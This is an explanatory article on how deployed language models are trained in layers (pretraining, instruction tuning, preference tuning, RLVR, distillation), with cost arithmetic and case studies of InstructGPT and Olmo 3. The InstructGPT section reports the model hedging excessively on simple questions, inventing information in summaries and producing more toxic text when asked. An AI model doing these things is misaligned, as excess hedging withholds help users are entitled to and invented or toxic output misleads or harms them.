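# How deployed AI models are built in layers: instruction tuning, preference tuning, domain adaptation, distillation and per-query adaptation

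## How a deployed model is built in layers, and how costs are shared

The AI models that people use through chat services, programming tools and company help desks are usually trained in several stages. A developer first trains a large general model on a vast amount of text, which is slow and expensive. Shorter stages then train the model to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer or work in a particular field, or pass its abilities to a smaller model that costs less to run. Another company may then add a stage of its own. Each stage builds on the previous one, so the finished product is a stack of layers, often with several owners. This structure determines who pays for each layer and which behaviors from the lower layers reach the user.

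### The base model

A large language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes the probabilities with a neural network, which is made of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Current models have billions to trillions of these weights, or parameters, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on training models after the base stage.

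Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The training program takes a passage, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and measures the error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really followed. If "Paris" came next and the network gave it a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3; at 50% it would be 0.7. The program then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and a gradient step moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

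new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

Developers often repeat this over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, by Lambert's figures, and they gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

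A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, because nothing in its training marked a question as a request. In the training text, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question, as in a quiz, or a complaint about the question, as on a forum, and the model spreads its probability over all of these. Lambert illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then went on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, treated the words as a question to answer. It named Bush, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

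In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) gave models of this kind another name, "foundation model", which they defined as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common basis for many others.

### The layers above it

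Post-training covers everything done to the weights after the base model is complete. It still proceeds by gradient steps. What changes is the material the model trains on and the way the program measures error. In their textbook order, the layers are these:

1. The base model supplies the general knowledge, the fluency and the broad abilities that the other layers draw on.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with responses to imitate, and so changes the form of its output from continuation to answer; where the examples are instructions, the usual name is instruction tuning.
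3. Preference tuning trains on judgements of which of two or more responses is better, and changes which of its possible responses the model tends to give.
4. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and makes the attempts that score well more probable, which changes how often it succeeds; in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right.
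5. Domain adaptation trains on material from one field or one customer, and changes what the model knows and how it behaves there.
6. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of a teacher model, and so moves behaviour into a different set of weights, often a smaller and cheaper one.
7. Per-query adaptation changes some of the weights while the model is answering, to suit the one input at hand.

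Prompts, retrieved documents and software tools do not count as layers in the sense used here. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, separates them from training because they add to the information available to the model as it answers, without changing its weights. A company that writes long instructions for its chatbot has configured a model without adding a layer.

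*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes three of the layers by what they teach the model: form for SFT, taste for preference tuning, and judgement for RLVR.

Researchers disagree about how much the upper layers change a model. One well-known position, which Lambert quotes from the paper *LIMA* (2023), is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the training that produces the base, and that later stages mainly select a format for talking to users. Results from reinforcement learning are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with no SFT beforehand. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. That gain is too large to be a change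 of format, but it could still mean that the base model could already reach the right answers occasionally and that training made it do so often. Verma leans towards this view, with a chapter entitled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for both effects, since strong guidance during training can lead a model to lines of reasoning that it would hardly ever have found alone. The more the upper layers merely reweight what the base can do, the more of its behaviour, good and bad, a product inherits from the base.

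Developers also deliberately limit how far the upper layers move the model. A model trained only to raise a score can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, so the training program commonly subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically the one that came out of SFT. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over text the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of that text's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and rises when the new model gives more probability to text that the reference would seldom produce. If the reference gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new model gives them 50% each, the divergence of the new model from the reference is about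 0.51. Swapping the models gives about 0.37, so the measure depends on which model comes first and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Lambert summarises the penalty as "don't change the model too much". Distillation uses the same measure to keep a model close to its teacher.

Developers repeat, interleave, split and merge the stages rather than running each once in the order listed. Lambert and Timbers (2026) give examples in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, which traces how recipes have changed since 2022. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds in which it filtered the model's own responses, applied SFT and then preference tuning, and used the best models of one round to start the next. For R1 in 2025, DeepSeek used a little SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT again on selected outputs, then more reinforcement learning. For MiMo Flash V2, from January 2026, Xiaomi split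 the work among about six specialist models, which then served as teachers for one general student. In Xiaomi's design, distillation is part of how the developer builds the main model and has little to do with shrinking it. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that distillation is a means of carrying useful behaviour from one stage or model to the next.

"Layer" is a convenient word for a stage of training that changes the model's weights. The numbering is only loose, because a model can go through the same kind of layer several times and can descend from more than one parent model.

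### What a query costs

Each layer has a fixed cost, which someone pays once to make it. Running the model has a marginal cost, which someone pays again for every query. If F_i is the fixed cost of layer i, N_i the number of queries served through that layer over its lifetime, and c the marginal cost of running the model, then

cost per query = F_1/N_1 + F_2/N_2 + … + c

or, more briefly, the sum over layers of F_i/N_i, plus c. The sum takes in every layer on the path to the model that answers. For a distilled student this includes the training of the teacher, although the teacher may also answer queries itself or train other students, and all that use counts towards its N. F_i should cover development compute (the experiments and failed runs behind a layer) as well as the final run that produced the released weights. And N_i is only a forecast when the developer spends the money. A base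 model that a rival overtakes after four months may never reach the number of queries its budget assumed.

Each further variant of a model usually costs less to make than the layer beneath it. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Türkoğlu reports that SFT and preference tuning together took less than 2% of the computing used for the base model, though this figure excludes the pay of the people who wrote and ranked the answers. Reinforcement learning has become much more expensive since then, so a later layer does not always cost less. Even a variant that was cheap to make may cost more per query than the base, because fewer queries share it.

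An example with invented figures shows the reversal.

| Layer (all figures invented) | Fixed cost | Queries that share it | Fixed cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $100 million | 1 trillion | $0.0001 |
| One customer's tune | $10,000 | 1 million | $0.01 |
| Adaptation to a single query | $0.05 | 1 | $0.05 |

The customer's tune costs a ten-thousandth as much to make as the base model but a hundred times as much per query. The single-query adaptation costs the least to make of the layers in the table, at five cents, but the most per query. A query that uses all three layers has a fixed cost of $0.0601, plus c, and the $100 million base model accounts for less than 0.2% of that $0.0601. The customer would have to send 100 million queries through its tune to bring the tune's cost per query down to the base model's. For the single-query adaptation, fixed and marginal cost are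 the same, because a new adaptation has to be paid for with each query.

An expensive layer can still be worth its fixed cost if it gives better answers or lowers c, for instance by letting a small model do the work of a large one. When it lowers c, the number of uses needed to break even is the fixed cost divided by the saving per use. *ML-Agent* (2025) does this calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers tuned to carry out machine-learning engineering. They put the one-time cost at $322.81, of which $214.47 went on example runs from a larger commercial model, $79.20 on SFT and $29.14 on reinforcement learning. Compared with prompting other models to do the same job, the tuning typically recovered its cost after a few thousand runs. The $322.81 excludes the cost of pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model, which others paid.

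The company that pays for the base model is often not the one that pays for the layers on top. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the common commercial arrangement, in which the provider keeps the weights private. A downstream firm supplies the data and pays the provider to fine-tune the model. The provider then hosts the tuned version and charges a further fee for its use. The firm bears the whole fixed cost of its own tune, but contributes to the cost of the base only through a small part of the usage fee, as every other customer does. Where a developer publishes its weights, a firm can build on the base without contributing to the base's fixed cost, F_1.

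The marginal cost c also varies. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the trade-off between the cost per token and the speed of generation. A provider can serve many users together cheaply, or serve fewer users faster. The cost also depends on the length of the output. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they reply use far more computing per query, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this disrupts a business that had resembled software, with large upfront costs and small costs for each extra customer. Each tenfold increase in computing at the time of use can raise the cost of using the model by up to ten times. When c is large, spreading the cost of the base over more queries saves little, and the advantage of the biggest providers narrows.

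There is still pressure to share the base model, though. Models this costly "must be used repeatedly for costs to amortize favorably", according to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). A large N makes the base cheap per query, but Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that all the models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects, which makes a shared base a single point of failure as well as a source of shared improvement. In the invented example, a fault that appears once in a million queries would show up about once in the life of the customer's tune. If the fault lay in the base and no later layer removed it, it would show up about a million times, across products from different makers. Whether later layers do remove such faults is an empirical question that the 2021 warning did not settle. Post-training can suppress a fault, leave it untouched, or add a new one that nobody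 was looking for. The safety question is therefore which traits of a base or teacher model survive later training, which are lost, and which arrive unnoticed.

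## InstructGPT: instruction tuning and learning from human preferences

InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022, is the oldest case considered here. It is convenient to study because OpenAI reported measurements for both the base model and the layers it added. Lambert and Timbers treat its procedure as the canonical recipe: SFT on written demonstrations, a reward model fitted to human rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

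*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers trained GPT-3 to follow instructions with help from about 40 contractors, whom they call labellers. They started with versions of GPT-3 that had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could do many tasks if the user set up the prompt cleverly, but it often treated a plain request as text to continue. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while the newly trained model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

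### Learning from demonstrations

The labellers first wrote model responses to 12,725 prompts. They also wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent ordinary GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. The other prompts came from customers using OpenAI's online test page. For a prompt x and a written response of n tokens, y_1 to y_n, the standard SFT loss is

SFT loss = −[log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))]

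This is the error measure, or loss, from base training, applied to good answers that people wrote as examples. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is −log(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.5. Gradient steps then make that response more probable.

OpenAI trained the SFT model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, which normally means that a model has begun to memorise its training data. But people's ratings of the responses kept rising, so OpenAI chose the final SFT model by reward-model score. The SFT loss measures how closely a model matches one labeller's wording, and a differently worded response can be just as good.

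### From rankings to a reward model

A demonstration also doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. In the second step, labellers therefore ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new last layer that produced a single number, the score r, in place of token probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians use to rate competitors from the results of their matches, turns two scores into a probability:

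P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the labeller did prefer A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way, 2.7 times as strongly. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so OpenAI shifted all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

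Pairs from one ranking overlap, since each response appears in several of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt at once, which solved the problem. When tested on labellers whose rankings it had not trained on, the reward model predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which labellers agreed with each other.

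### Optimising against the score

In the third step, the SFT model wrote responses to 31,144 more customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the SFT model's weights. PPO uses another network to predict each response's score. It makes tokens more probable if their response scores above the prediction, and less probable if it scores below. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction from its value when the model wrote the response, moving it further doesn't improve PPO's training objective, which keeps each update small.

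The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here π is the model in training, y is a response it has just written, π_SFT is the SFT model, and z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The first term rewards responses that labellers would probably like.

The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to the SFT model. Most of the reward model's training pairs came from SFT models, so its scores are least reliable for text those models would rarely write. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If every token of a 100-token response is 22% more probable than under the SFT model, the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probabilities under the two models is about 20 and the penalty is 0.4, which would reduce a score of 2.0 to 1.6. Human ratings were poor both with no penalty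 and with one a hundred times larger.

OpenAI added the third term to limit forgetting, after the first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on standard tests. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the version that includes this term.

### What the tuning gained and lost

In the main evaluation, labellers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, the figure fell to 71%, so careful prompting could recover some of what tuning had added.

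The labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model costs far less to run, so a modest upfront cost made each query much cheaper, at least for customers who wanted what the labellers wanted. The smaller model was still less capable. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, it scored 23.9 against 35.3 for the large GPT-3.

The choice of training data also mattered. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted brainstorming and open-ended writing.

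PPO alone caused losses that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the largest models, tested with worked examples in the prompts.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
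| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss here, but much less of it without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and the mixed version 15.2. A stronger KL penalty could not replace the mixing. In trials on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a penalty a hundred times the normal size still left a loss and lowered the reward, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts and does not directly constrain how the model handles other text.

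Mixing pretraining text into the tuning can also bring back traits that tuning alone removes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time and its PPO version 55%. Mixing in pretraining text lowered the PPO version's rate to 30%. The largest model kept most of its gain.

Other changes were mixed. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for offensive language, the largest InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, averaging 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale compared with 0.29. Training the model to follow instructions had also made it better at following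 harmful ones. InstructGPT also hedged too much, for example about whether a cannonball would destroy a pumpkin. The researchers suspect this happened because they told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

The tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to train the base model. Ouyang and colleagues give 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest SFT model, 60 for the largest PPO model with pretraining text, and 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at a million billion operations a second.) These figures are for single training runs. The researchers say only that the whole effort, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

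### Does such tuning add abilities or select them?

InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its tuning data was more than 96% English and contained little code. GPT-3 could also do both, but it needed more careful prompting. This fits the view that tuning mainly selects a format for abilities the base model already has. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*.

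If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, in 65%. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. In a separate trial with a smaller model, using up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not improve the results.

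These results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they may seem. The percentages include ties, and a judge who compares two answers for general quality will reward good form, which a little tuning should supply if the hypothesis is right. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. Token-by-token comparisons are more direct evidence. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which base models and their chat versions differed mostly in a narrow set of stylistic words, but it also finds signs that reasoning is less superficial.

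The hypothesis holds up less well on tests with right and wrong answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), Raghavendra and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's style stops improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of the change is superficial, which it defined as whatever a model could gain from retraining its output layer alone. Those gains were not enough for reasoning tasks.

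Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer both objections with a sharper definition. They define the information that adaptation has to supply as the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score using the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or added weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72% on school mathematics problems. The base models they tested scored between 3% and 30% unaided. Retraining the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, so they regard it as a poor test of what a base model contains. They accept that the last few points of accuracy may need far more information.

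They also measured what post-training adds. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. The post-training data included training problems for the same test, which may explain part of the difference. Another weakness of the definition is that it ignores running time. A few kilobytes of code that checks answers and runs reinforcement learning for a month would count as a short program, however much the model learned.

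The strongest arguments against the view that training only selects among existing abilities come from reinforcement learning. Researchers usually test this view with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the view is right, the base model should catch up with the trained model when given enough attempts, and on mathematics and programming it often does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reasoned in ways their base models already could, and that the range of problems they could solve often shrank. In a run that Verma describes, success at the first attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

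Models that use tools over many steps have given different results. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after reinforcement learning, did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as attempts increased, across several algorithms and base models. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the starting model solved 77, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained by SFT on the same material solved 73.

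The gain over the starting model is weak evidence, because it comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with SFT is firmer, because the reinforcement-learning version solved nine questions that the SFT version missed and missed only one that the SFT version solved. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not begin from a true base model.

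Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reweighting of strategies that the starting model already had. That sounds like selection, but in a long task selection can produce something that looks new. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about one time in three. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding partial progress raised one behaviour from about 0.5% of attempts to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as learning a new behaviour, but it could also be selection, since the base model already produced the behaviour occasionally.

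When every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding a little help from a teacher on selected problems. Success within 256 attempts then improved more consistently than under plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though some of the new ability came from the teacher.

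The hypothesis therefore describes InstructGPT's layers of tuning fairly well, but long reinforcement learning less well. Where it holds, the right prompt may still bring out behaviour that tuning has made rare, as InstructGPT's response to requests for offensive text suggests.

### Whose preferences

InstructGPT's tuning reflected the judgements of the particular people who labelled its data. Nineteen of the labellers answered a survey about themselves. Of these, the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. To save money, usually only one person labelled each comparison, so the data doesn't show most disagreements between labellers.

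OpenAI's researchers shaped the labels too. They screened applicants partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, wrote the instructions, and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person might have ranked the same two answers differently in each.

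Some evidence suggests that the result was not peculiar to those 40 people. A separate group of labellers, whom OpenAI had not screened, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. However, these labellers came through the same hiring companies and worked on prompts from the same customers, who had been selected from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a specific group of people for a specific use, and say they do not claim that their labellers, their customers or they themselves are "the right source of preferences". They add that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggest that different groups might one day use models tuned to their own values.

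## Olmo 3: what each training stage added and what it cost

OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT cover single training runs and leave out the experiments behind them. Outsiders can follow the whole process for Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. The institute published the weights, training data, code, logs and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages and reports test scores after each one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports what each stage cost, including the failed runs. Morrison and Smith also helped build the models.

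Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with two main variants. Think writes out a long chain of reasoning (a thinking trace) before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. Neither variant was at the frontier even when it was released, so the scores matter here mainly for how they changed from stage to stage.

### Three stages of base training

The base model went through three stages of next-token training, each on different data. The first was ordinary pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three-quarters of these came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion by filtering and removing duplicates. They then repeated the pages that a quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times each. They stopped training the 32B model a little early, at 5.5 trillion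 tokens.

The next stage, midtraining, is much shorter. It used 100 billion tokens of data chosen to strengthen particular abilities. To test a candidate source with little compute, the team trained a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a model trained on web text alone. The team then tested promising sources in full-length trials, which showed that strengthening some abilities could weaken others. Compared with the final mix, a mix rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, with no question-answering data, gave a higher average mathematics score (60.8 versus 57.3) but a lower score on non-science multiple-choice questions (69.6 versus 77.4).

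The third stage extended the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. It used 50 billion tokens of training data for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. About a third of this data was long documents, and the rest came from the midtraining mix, to limit forgetting.

| Average score, 32B base model | After pretraining | After midtraining | After long-context extension |
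|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Programming | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Multiple choice, other | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Short written answers | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

Midtraining raised the mathematics score by 21 points using less than 3% of pretraining's computing time. Part of this gain came from averaging the weights of two midtraining runs, which scored lower separately, at 66.8 and 65.4. The long-context stage then lowered the mathematics score by 8 points, even though two-thirds of its data was of a kind already used in training.

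Midtraining also makes the distinction between a base model and an adapted one less clear, because the released "base" has already been trained on a good deal of assistant behaviour. About 6% of the midtraining tokens were instructions with responses, and another 8% were thinking traces, many of them written by other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a trial on an earlier mix, including both kinds of data raised the average base score from 48.8 to 50.7. When the team tried instruction data that contained the special markers for the start and end of a chat turn, the model began to put those markers in its answers. Its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers.

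### Imitating reasoning, and the fork between Think and Instruct

Post-training starts with SFT on about 2.25 million prompts paired with thinking traces and answers. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses, so this stage is also a form of distillation. The team expected unwanted traits to carry over with the reasoning, so they removed responses that mentioned other developers or had too many Chinese characters, and traces that reflected Chinese political values. The final SFT model for Think averages the weights of two runs with different step sizes.

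Instruct starts from the same thinking SFT model, although its users never see a thinking trace. In a 7B trial, starting there raised Instruct's average score from 44.5 to 47.8 without making its answers much longer. Instruct then goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, with the traces removed and new examples of using software tools added. Both variants then go through DPO and RLVR, each with its own data.

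### Direct preference optimisation

InstructGPT needed a reward model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) to learn from preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without both. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with the objective from InstructGPT's third step, minus the pretraining term. Training should make this average as large as possible over the responses y that the model π writes to a prompt x:

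average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model (the one that came out of SFT) and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Now define another model, π*, by

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. With this definition, the objective for a given prompt becomes

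β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible model is π*. π* gives each response its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because that would mean adding up every possible response. But the definition of π* also gives the reward in terms of the model:

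r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The model's own probabilities now do the job of the reward model.

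Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?", the preferred response says that 91 is 7 × 13, the rejected one says that it is prime, and β is 0.1. At the start the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are 0, the implied chance of preferring the right answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the logarithms is 1.39, the implied chance rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. To bring that chance to 90%, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting value. For 100-token responses, it would be enough for each token of the preferred one to become about 12% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less.

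DPO takes little compute because both responses already exist, so the program only has to compute their probabilities under the two models and take a gradient step. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

The DPO paper left open how well the method would generalise to unfamiliar prompts and whether too much of it would do harm. In trials for Olmo 3 Instruct, scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and adding more either did not help or lowered them. Competition mathematics scores were still improving at that point. The team therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

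### Delta learning

People chose the better response in each comparison for InstructGPT, but the Olmo 3 team built most of its preference pairs without having anyone compare the responses. It used delta learning, an idea from earlier work by Geng and colleagues that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either one. For each of Think's 200,000 prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

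An experiment on a 7B development model compared two ways of training on the same preference pairs. The model initially averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered its score on every test and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, with gains of 7.5 points on the 2025 AIME (a school mathematics competition) and 5.6 on programming problems.

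Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen's responses were weaker than the data the model had already imitated. This is slightly at odds with Qwen3 32B's average of 83.2 on the same tests, well above that of the model trained on its responses. The difference between the two losses may also be part of the explanation. SFT pulls the model towards everything in a Qwen response, including its wording and habits, whereas DPO pulls it mostly towards what distinguishes the strong response from the weak one, because whatever they have in common tends to cancel.

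The larger Qwen model writes answers that are longer as well as better, so a model tuned on such pairs also learns to be wordy. For Instruct, the team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat pairs. This lowered some scores after DPO, but the finished 7B model did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of a fixed length limit. The team noticed the length difference because length is easy to measure, but a subtler difference between the two Qwen models could pass into Olmo 3 unnoticed.

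Instruct's data also included pairs that a GPT model had judged, and these also needed a clear difference in quality between the two responses. When the team updated their older method with a better judge and better models to write the responses, the average score did not improve (55.4, against 55.5 with the old data), because the responses were now all good and differed little in quality. Adding responses from weak models, and always using the worst response as the rejected one, raised the average to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

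### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In RLVR, the model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a program checks the result. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs tests, and for instructions with precise constraints, it checks whether the response meets all of them. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also included general chat, which no program can check, so Qwen3 32B graded those responses between 0 and 1. The name RLVR fits this part only loosely, because the reward depends on another model's judgment.

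Olmo 3 uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's score-predicting network with a simple average. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and each rollout i gets an advantage:

A_i = r_i − average reward of the group

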